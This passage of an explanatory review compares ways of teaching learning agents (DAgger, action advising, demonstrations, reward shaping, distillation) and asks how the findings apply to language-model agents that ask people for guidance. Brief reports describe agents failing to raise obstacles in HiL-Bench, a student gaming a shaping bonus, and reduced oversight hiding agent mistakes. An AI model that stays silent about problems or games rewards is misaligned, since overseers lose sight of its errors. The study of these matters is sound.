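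A DAgger student takes its own actions and uses the teacher's labels only as training targets. DAgger therefore works without a reward, but unlike action advising, it trains the student only to match the teacher.

The original DAgger method assumes unlimited access to the teacher, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Later versions reduce the number of labels. In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to step in. ThriftyDAgger sets a target for the number of interventions, which makes it the version most similar to advising under a budget.

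### One lap or 1,000 corrections

A lap in the racing game takes about 1,000 actions at five per second, or a little over three minutes. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 actions to give. It could drive one demonstration lap or label states from the laps of a student that has already practised a little. The table uses made-up numbers, with the student spending 70% of its time in the centre of the track, 20% off-centre and 10% near the edge.

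| Position of the kart | One demonstration lap | Every 20th state of the student's laps | Every state where the student is off-centre or near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 950 | 700 | 0 |
| Off-centre | 50 | 200 | 667 |
| Near the edge | 0 | 100 | 333 |
| Driving time | 3 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 minutes |

The demonstration covers the whole track but never shows how to get back from the edge. Labelling every 20th state covers some recoveries, but takes over an hour if someone has to watch all the driving. The labels in the last column are mostly for recoveries, so they help only if the student can already drive normally. A beginner would keep falling off at the first bend, so most of the corrections would be for that bend.

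These figures are for a student that takes its own action after each label, as in DAgger. If it followed the suggestions instead, it would return to the centre, fall less often and visit fewer states near the edge. At five steps per recovery, 1,000 suggestions would be enough for 200 recoveries.

The Pac-Man experiments include a similar comparison. Early advising uses the budget much like a demonstration, while mistake correcting spreads it over the student's own games. Mistake correcting worked better, but the teacher had to watch far more of the student's play.

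### Demonstrations as a head start

A student with a reward can use demonstrations without copying them forever. In *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor describe an experiment by Smart and Kaelbling in which a robot learned to drive around an obstacle to a target. It needed 15 example runs before it could reach the target by itself. Without examples, a simulated robot that started three metres away with no obstacle reached the target in 18.7% of runs, even with a week of simulated time. Occasional advice would probably not have helped much unless it came often enough to lead the robot all the way to the reward.

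In another task, a simulated soccer game in which a team tries to keep the ball, a person demonstrated 20 episodes in under three minutes, and a program summarised them as four rules that influenced the students' choices. With the best of three ways of using these rules, students reached an average of 14 seconds of possession after 7.9 hours of simulated practice, while students without demonstrations needed 13.5 hours. All the students ended up better than the person, including those that had no demonstrations.

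Deep Q-learning from demonstrations applies the idea to deep networks. The student keeps the demonstrations permanently in its stored experience, and training pushes the Q-value of each demonstrated action above those of the other actions by a set margin. One good demonstration can therefore have a lasting effect, as good advice can when a student trains a separate network on it.

### Comparisons at equal effort

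Three studies each compared demonstrations with corrections on the same task. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026), a program taught a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. In *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026), people controlled a simulated robot hand in virtual reality. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people taught a real robot to separate one object from a group.

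| Study and task | Equal amount | Success with demonstrations only | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues | 26,373 labels | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues | 111,555 labels | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Zurbrügg and colleagues, moving a pan | 150 samples | 50% | 72% |
| Zurbrügg and colleagues, opening a drawer | 150 samples | 93% | 97% |
| Zurbrügg and colleagues, turning a valve | 150 samples | 98% | 97% |
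| Laskey and colleagues | 60 runs | 60% | 40% |

In the study by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, 26,373 labels for states the student visited were more useful than four times as many for states the teacher visited. The true total may be higher, because the student had presumably trained on other labels before it could reach useful states on its own. Unlike a person, the teacher could also see every object, including those hidden from the student, and give a probability for each of 16 movements.

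The comparison by Zurbrügg and colleagues is fairer to people. After each failed attempt, the operator saw three two-second clips of the moments when the student was most uncertain, chose one, and took over from that point. This took only 0.7 to 2.3 seconds longer per sample than an ordinary demonstration. Watching the whole attempt to find the moment took about eight seconds more and gave similar results. However, each correction lasted until the end of the episode, so it involved much more than one suggestion.

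In the study by Laskey and colleagues, people watched half-speed videos and marked with a mouse what the robot should have done, without seeing where their corrections would have led. When five of them later labeled their own demonstrations the same way, the labels matched their original movements poorly, with correlations of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. So the 20-point gap may be due more to how people had to give corrections than to the states they were correcting.

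Action advice avoids this problem because the student carries out the suggestion while the person watches. But *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constantly switching between a robot's actions and a person's makes the system oscillate, so people find it hard to give corrections. I expect this to matter less in slow tasks with a few distinct actions.

Corrections also help only on tasks that allow them. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), corrections beat extra demonstrations on four tasks at totals of both 250 and 300 episodes. A fifth task, rotating a marker within a robot's hand, allowed no corrections, so the robot went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning. Sometimes neither demonstrations nor corrections are enough. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) tried DAgger on two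 animal-tracking tasks where behavioral cloning had 0% accuracy, and accuracy stayed at 0%. The paper concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model.

None of these comparisons tested advice against an equal number of demonstrated actions for a reinforcement learning student. They support correcting students in the states they reach themselves, but they don't directly test action advising.

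### Counting runs or counting states

Which way of teaching looks better can depend on how effort is counted. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) counted whole runs, with the teacher's action recorded at every step. They proved that if the student's model can represent the teacher's policy, no interactive method can in general beat well-trained behavioural cloning. This fits the simulations by Laskey and colleagues in 100 random grid worlds, where corrections were better for a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared with a model flexible enough to copy the teacher exactly.

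Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual states instead. Let $N$ be the number of corrections, $H$ the number of steps in a run, $R$ the highest possible total reward, and $B$ the number of policies the student considers. Let $\mu$ be the most that a single mistake can lose, and $C$ the cost of a correction relative to one demonstrated action. For the same total cost, the limits on the student's loss are roughly

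$$\text{corrections: } \frac{\mu H \log B}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{demonstrations: } \frac{R H \log B}{C N}$$

Corrections have the better guarantee if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. If a run is worth up to 100 points and no mistake loses more than 5, a correction could use several times as much of the teacher's budget as a demonstrated action and still be worthwhile. In tests on four simulated movement tasks, corrections matched or beat demonstrations on several of them with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

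Li and Zhang also show why combining demonstrations and corrections can work better than using either alone. In their example, an agent moves along a cliff edge, where a wrong step is fatal, and sometimes lands on a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that the teacher never enters. A student with only demonstrations gets trapped there, while one with only corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. Demonstrations of the edge plus a few questions to the teacher in the rest area solve both problems.

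### Teaching through the reward

Reward shaping adds an extra reward to guide the student. A careless bonus can change which policy is best. For example, if every step towards a goal earns a point and steps away lose nothing, the student can earn unlimited points by walking back and forth. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adding

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

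to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the student does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

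The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The reward plus $F$ then averages zero for the best action and is negative for worse ones, so the student needs to look only one step ahead. A trained teacher can supply good estimates of these values, but a person usually has to invent a rough measure, such as the angle of a pole. Brys and Taylor warn that most papers leave out how much tuning this takes. They also warn that when shaping uses potentials for actions, giving a desired action a potential of 1 and everything else 0 can produce an immediate shaping reward of −1 for that action, which discourages it.

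Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, proposes delivering advice as an added penalty. In a grid world, a student learned to catch randomly moving prey and lost a point per step. A trained teacher applied one of three penalties:

- 10 points for any action other than the teacher's choice.
- 10 points only for the action the teacher rated worst.
- A penalty proportional to how much worse the action was than the teacher's choice.

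The first greatly sped up early learning, but the student levelled off below the level ordinary Q-learning eventually reached. Reid thinks the teacher kept penalising moves that were improvements. Penalising only the worst action helped less at first but did less harm later, and Reid considers it the most useful of the three.

These penalties aren't potential-based, so they can change the best policy. When Reid also gave a bonus for correct actions, the student hardly learned at all, probably because it pursued the bonus instead of the prey. If the bonus exceeds the one point lost per step, the student earns more by never finishing. Ordinary action advice can't create this incentive because it doesn't change the reward. Reid also ignored the advice budget, and the proportional penalty needs the teacher at every step.

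### Evaluating actions

Evaluation requires less skill than demonstration, since people can often recognise good play that they couldn't produce. But a judgement is less informative than a suggestion. If the agent has four possible actions, calling one bad still leaves three to choose from, whereas a suggestion identifies a single action. In the Mountain Car trial by Bignold and colleagues, people's judgements were also far less accurate than their suggestions.

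A student can learn more from evaluation if it also learns what a teacher's silence means. Brys and Taylor describe a method that infers whether a particular person tends to stay silent after good actions or bad ones, and using it improved learning. Under a fixed budget, silence could also mean that the teacher has run out of advice.

The best way to evaluate depends on the task. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues used programs to judge a student's moves in grid worlds with several equally good routes. In one world, one route ran past deadly pits and another was safe. Approving only the safe route worked best. Even approving only the risky route worked faster than approving both, and students reached near-optimal rewards after about 109 episodes instead of 177. When students started from random places in a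 larger world, approving every good action worked best, because they needed to know what to do everywhere. The study compared styles of evaluation, not evaluation with action advice, but advice that always follows one policy probably has a similar effect. It narrows the search, which helps only if the student can stay near that policy's route.

### What a trained teacher can reveal in one query

In policy distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ for all the actions in a state, usually by reducing

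$$\sum_a p_T(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{p_T(a \mid s)}{p_S(a \mid s)}$$

where $p_S$ are the student's own probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives left 48%, right 47%, up 4% and down 1%. A single suggestion would be "left", and the student couldn't tell that right is almost as good or that the teacher nearly always avoids down. If the teacher instead suggested actions at random according to these probabilities, the student would need about 380 suggestions in the same state to estimate the 47% to within five percentage points.

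A network calculates a probability for every action whenever it chooses one, so these probabilities require no extra computation. People may know that two moves are about equally good, but they can't report that one move should get a probability of 47% and another 4%, especially not several times a second.

The difference is even larger with language models, which choose from tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token given the text before it. The training therefore covers the student's own mistakes, as in DAgger, which *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites. A 1,000-token answer gets feedback at 1,000 points, as many as a Pac-Man teacher's entire advice budget. Yu and colleagues trained their household-task students partly this way.

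*More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) describes a method that turns the teacher's scores into an extra reward for each token. It checks whether answers the teacher favours earn higher rewards, and adjusts the teacher's influence accordingly. Reid's penalties had no such check. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a task and a stronger model takes over at a random step. This produces examples of how to continue from situations the student created, and doesn't require the stronger model's probabilities.

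### Conditions that favour each channel

- Demonstrations suit tasks where rewards are rare or absent and the teacher can perform the whole task. They are also safer than correction labels if people would have to give the labels afterwards from a video.
- Correction labels suit a student that has no reward but already knows the basics, in a task where it can recover from mistakes. They work best if the teacher is a program or can take over and see the result.
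- Potential-based shaping suits a task with an obvious measure of progress and a teacher who can't be present during training.
- Evaluation suits a teacher who can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, provided the task is slow enough to make clear which action each mark refers to.
- Policy distillation suits a teacher that is a network with accessible probabilities, and a student with the same set of actions.
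- Action advice suits a student that has its own reward and may eventually outperform its teacher, especially if the two use different software or perceive the task differently. The teacher must be able to answer in time, and the student must already reach some rewards or get enough consecutive advice to find them.

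## Do these findings apply to AI agents that ask people for guidance?

Only some of these findings apply. AI agents built on language models now take on long tasks, so a few answers from a person may have to cover a lot of work. But most of these agents don't learn from an answer unless a system stores it, some of their mistakes can't be undone, and nobody has a trained teacher's Q-values to show which decisions matter. Experiments with language models support storing answers and show that two or three questions can bring most of the benefit of asking. The evidence for saving help for the most important decisions is less direct.

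### Where the comparison breaks down

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Suppose an agent may ask three questions while working alone on a task that would take a skilled person 24 hours. It gets one answer for every eight hours the person would need.

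| | Action advising in games | An agent that asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | After every step | Often none after release |
| Teacher | Usually a program that can watch every step | A person with other work to do |
| Advice | One of a few actions | An answer, an approval or a demonstration |
| Limit | 50 to 300,000 suggestions per training run | Often one to ten questions per task |
| Importance | Range of the teacher's Q-values | No direct equivalent |
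| Mistakes | The game restarts | Some are permanent |

In Pac-Man, a suggestion gives the student a good move now and corrects a Q-value that affects later moves. An agent whose model stays fixed gets only the first benefit. If a person tells it today not to book flights before 8 a.m., it will have to ask again next week, unless the answer goes into a memory the agent reads or into new training data. This also weakens the usual argument for early advice, that a beginner can learn from almost anything. Early answers may still be more useful within a single task, since they can affect all the work that follows.

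Average learning speed is the wrong measure when some mistakes are permanent. Zhan and Taylor's convergence proof requires the student to keep trying every action in every state, which makes no sense if one of those actions deletes a company's only copy of its records. Two agents that each fail at ten tasks in 1,000 have the same success rate, even if one agent's failures are all harmless and one of the other's is that deletion. Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 irreversible actions has an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

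A person can't supply Q-values, and the agent's own estimates may be a poor substitute. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on customer-service and shopping requests from simulated customers. In one version, the agent listed possible interpretations of a request, gave each a probability, and estimated how much the answer to a question would raise the probability of the leading one. It asked only if that gain was large enough. With three GPT models and a limit of one to three questions, this agent asked about as many questions as an agent given only the limit, but its average task score was 4.5 points lower out of 100.

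In a related run without the limit, the agent's estimates had no correlation with another model's ratings of how valuable the questions were. The comparison covers only questions the agent had already approved, which narrows the range and tends to hide a correlation. The estimates also measured uncertainty about what the customer wanted, not how much the answer would affect the task. Still, students in games had a similar problem when they asked for advice in states where the answer made no difference.

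Other agents ask too little. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes GPT models as working quickly and overconfidently. On the benchmark's software tasks, GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.5 questions per task, compared with 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even Opus asked about only 49% of the obstacles planted in the software and database tasks.

### A web agent that learns from its failures

Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier for a learned rule about when to call a stronger model, studied an agent that keeps learning after release. The student has 3 billion parameters. The teacher is OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which the system may call only after the student fails. When the teacher succeeds, the system pairs the two runs and, before the next task arrives, trains the student to make the teacher's actions more likely and its own failed actions less likely.

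To decide whether to call, the system looks up the ten most similar earlier failures on which it called the teacher. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the teacher solved task $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be larger for more similar tasks. The estimated chance that the teacher will succeed is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The system calls the teacher if $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.30 or 0.35, depending on the set of tasks. It also calls the teacher if the weights add up to less than 0.5, because it has then seen too few similar tasks to judge. For example, if the teacher solved one of four equally similar tasks, $\hat{p}$ is 0.25 and the system doesn't call the teacher.

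Another rule shortens the training data to three or four steps from each run. It keeps the actions in the teacher's run that the student was least likely to take and the actions in the failed run that the student is most likely to repeat. In a task about filling in a form with autocomplete, the rule removed the teacher's final click on "Submit", which the student was already likely to make, and kept two steps where the student had clicked it too soon.

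The harder of the two test sets had 150 tasks, and the teacher solved 73 of them on its own. DPO and SimPO are standard methods for training on pairs of good and bad runs.

| Training method | When the system calls the teacher | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 14 | 0 |
| Copying successful demonstrations | After failures | 17 | 128 |
| DPO | After failures | 41 | 105 |
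| DPO, shortened runs | Selectively | 39 | 76.5 |
| SimPO | After failures | 50 | 97.5 |
| SimPO, shortened runs | Selectively | 46 | 77 |

How the student used the demonstrations mattered more than when the system requested them. Copying alone added three solved tasks and took 128 calls. With SimPO, the selective version made 21% fewer calls, kept 32 of the 36 extra solved tasks gained from teaching, and cut training computation by almost half.

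The calling rule itself was only moderately better than chance. In a replay of 111 failures, of which the teacher could solve 40, the rule triggered 85 calls to the teacher, which produced 35 successful demonstrations. The same number of calls made at random would have produced about 31.

The study defines a budget for teacher calls mathematically, but the runs set no maximum. The results therefore show how many calls the rule saves, but are less informative about how to allocate a fixed number. The teacher also never gets tired, whereas a person who needed two minutes per demonstration would take more than two and a half hours to give 77. The system also lets the student fail before the teacher helps, which is acceptable on a practice website but not when a failed attempt sends money to the wrong account.

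### A robot that limits its own calls for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, tested a robot that calls a person when its situation is unfamiliar or when it will probably fail. The robot first learns from demonstrations, and then learns from what the person does after each call. It has no trained teacher's Q-values, so it estimates both quantities itself:

- Novelty is the disagreement among several policies, each trained on a different sample of the person's actions.
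- Risk is $1 - Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action $a$.

The person chooses how often the robot should call for help, and the robot sets its novelty and risk thresholds from the states it has already visited. With a target of 1%, it calls when a state would rank among the most novel 1% or the riskiest 1%. The person then keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and its risk is below the median. Setting the thresholds this way avoids tuning them for each task, but calls can exceed the target. In the main test, novelty triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the target.

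In that test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The last column shows how often the robot succeeded without help after training.

| Method | Calls or interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
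| LazyDAgger (calls when it expects to act differently from the person) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (the person watches and decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| Demonstrations only | – | – | 24% |

ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from more training data. But the amount of data can't explain all of the advantage, because ThriftyDAgger's risk-only version used far more human actions than its novelty-only version and did no better.

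Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. People played a card-matching game between calls when using methods in which the robots call for help, but HG-DAgger required them to watch all three robots, which left no time for the game.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
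| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |

People also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger than with constant watching. This is much better evidence for letting a learner call for help than the Pac-Man tests provide, because real people supervised the robot and had something else to do. However, the robot repeated one task many times, and a program could check whether it had succeeded. An agent that moves a company's database once has no such record of successes and failures from which to estimate its risk.

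### How many questions should an agent ask?

*Ask Less, Ask Better* gives the most detailed figures. Without a limit, its agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per conversation. The study scored the customer's effort as one unit per question, plus up to one more if the question was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A fairly clear and useful question might count as 1.4 units. The table shows averages over eight models.

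| Maximum questions | Reduction in customer effort | Points lost from the task score | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The study also reports that agents with these limits kept 86% to 94% of their total score. They earned most of that score without asking anything, so these percentages make the limits look better than they are. The last column is more informative and shows the same diminishing returns as budgets in games. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced customer effort by only 16%.

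The models differed widely in how much they gained from asking questions. When helping telecom customers with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. If each unit of effort is worth three points, the best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five.

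Other experiments also found that the best limit varies. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), agents could ask one, two or three questions before searching. A second question helped every model, but a third helped only some. A GPT model did best with one or two questions and ERNIE did best with three, so a comparison at a single limit can be misleading, as it was in the MinAtar games. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that success on airline and retail tasks rose up to a middle limit and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because extra answers distracted the agent.

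*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained agents with question limits ranging from the minimum a task required to four more than that. The agents succeeded more often with higher limits, but they also asked more questions than they needed to.

A limit on questions doesn't fully limit the work of answering them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, each message counted as one question but contained about two. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) allows ten questions per conversation and, in its main runs, also penalises agent messages over 100 words and user replies over 50.

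### Saving help for decisions that matter

Removing the risk test from ThriftyDAgger cut the robot's success rate from 73% to 49%, which is good evidence for this idea outside games. In Pac-Man, a teacher that considered how important each state was did much better when it could also see that the student was about to make a mistake.

For a language-model agent, the main difficulty is knowing which decisions are important. Serious failures are rare, so the agent has little data for learning to predict them, and it won't ask about a danger it underestimates. A person can get around this by listing the kinds of action that always need approval, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Similarly, in the customer-service tests in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules require don't count toward the limit on questions.

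A limit also needs a rule for what happens once it is reached. A Pac-Man student goes back to choosing its own moves. The customer-service agents are told to continue with reasonable defaults and their best judgement. That works when the missing detail is a shoe size, but an agent about to delete files should stop and wait. Exempting permanent actions from the limit therefore seems sensible, but none of these experiments measured whether it prevents serious mistakes.

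### Letting the agent screen and the person decide

ThriftyDAgger's user study supports this arrangement more strongly than the joint rule in Pac-Man does, since that rule reduced the teacher's attention by only about a tenth. But a person who looks only when an agent asks never sees the problems the agent fails to raise. If agents miss half of the obstacles in their tasks, as Opus did in HiL-Bench, good decisions about the other half aren't enough. Checking a random sample of the decisions the agent didn't ask about would at least show how much it misses.

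Screening gets harder when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can each search for missing information, ask the person, or get on with other parts of the task. Suppose an agent has already asked, has no other work and is waiting for a person who isn't available. Another search is worthwhile if

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

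where $q$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's answer, $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $a$ is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and $c$ is the cost of the search. If $\eta$ and $w$ are 1 and $a$ is 0.5, a successful search saves 3. A search that costs 0.1 is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%.

They also prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that existing records contain the answer. Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which is even less urgent but which only the person can resolve. The person should then answer B first, because the records will probably resolve A, leaving the person free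 to answer C.

The proposed method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. It came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average in 864 simulated cases, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows the chance of finding each answer in the records. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents that misjudge the value of their own questions.

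### Correcting mistakes before they happen

Mistake correcting did best in Pac-Man but required the student to announce every move and wait before making it. This is less of an obstacle for many language-model agents, because they can describe a planned action in words and a draft email can wait for approval without harm.

The person's time is still a problem. In Pac-Man, the teacher assessed about 72 states for every correction it made. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to read each planned action would read for 12 minutes per correction. They would also have to recognise the mistake, which may be difficult in a task that takes an expert many hours. It therefore seems best to review actions that can't be undone in advance and let the agent try the rest, as the web agent did. But in that study, a model gave the corrections, after the agent had failed. The advantage of correcting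 an agent's intended actions was found in games, and it is not known whether people could do this well for language-model agents.

### Storing answers

Storing answers has the most direct support. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Agents first helped the users with everyday tasks and could ask about their preferences. Later, the agents had to act while the user was offline. Only an agent's first relevant decision counted, because nobody was there to correct it.

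Without special instructions, the eight models made the right decision in 15% to 24% of cases. When the system gave them the relevant preference, they were right in 83% to 97%. Encouraging or requiring them to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of the gap between these two conditions for any model. When required to ask, seven of the models asked roughly one question per session, but only 6% to 10% of those questions revealed a preference that mattered later.

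The agents were much better at using answers than at getting them. When the instructions only encouraged asking, four models learned enough preferences for a useful comparison, and they applied 78% to 100% of those preferences correctly. Storing answers can therefore prevent repeated questions, but the agent still has to work out what to ask. In games, the teacher largely solves that problem by suggesting an action for the student's current state.

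*Ask Less, Ask Better* found a smaller benefit within single conversations. Its agents checked each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers, which reduced customer effort by 13% and lowered the task score by less than one point. Without the record, the same check lowered the score even at equal customer effort, so the benefit depended on the record. Keeping the customer's exact words also worked better than keeping only a summary.

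Stored answers can mislead an agent, just as old advice held back students in games. The preferences in Wu and colleagues' test never changed, and each later decision had one correct answer. Real preferences depend on the situation, and someone who avoids crowds might still go to a friend's wedding. Agents can also store things the user never said. On the shopping tasks, the memory check sometimes treated options on a product page as the customer's known preferences, so the agent didn't ask about them. Recording when and why a person gave an answer would probably help, but these experiments didn't test that.

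### Counting watching as a cost

Both Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man tests and ThriftyDAgger's user study show that the number of interventions can be a poor measure of a person's work. Hoque and colleagues define the burden of an intervention method as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of human actions per intervention. Using the ring-threading figures, the burden per episode is $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L + 20.3$ for HG-DAgger. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if switching takes as long as about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is exactly what makes HG-DAgger so demanding.

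The number of questions is also an imperfect measure of how tiring a conversation with a language model is. When two annotators in *Ask Less, Ask Better* compared pairs of conversations with different numbers of questions, they found the one with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. When the numbers were equal, the study's measure of effort agreed with the annotators 75% of the time, mainly because it accounted for questions that weren't worth asking.

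Asking fewer questions doesn't always lower the total cost either, because waiting adds to it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself, which makes it worth asking earlier. Asking earlier raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55.

Treating human attention as something to minimize could also encourage people to cut the monitoring that catches problems an agent doesn't report. The system would then look efficient partly because nobody sees its mistakes. The ten people in the robot study supervised each method for only 350 steps, far too few to show whether someone who answers an agent's questions every day would start approving its requests without reading them.
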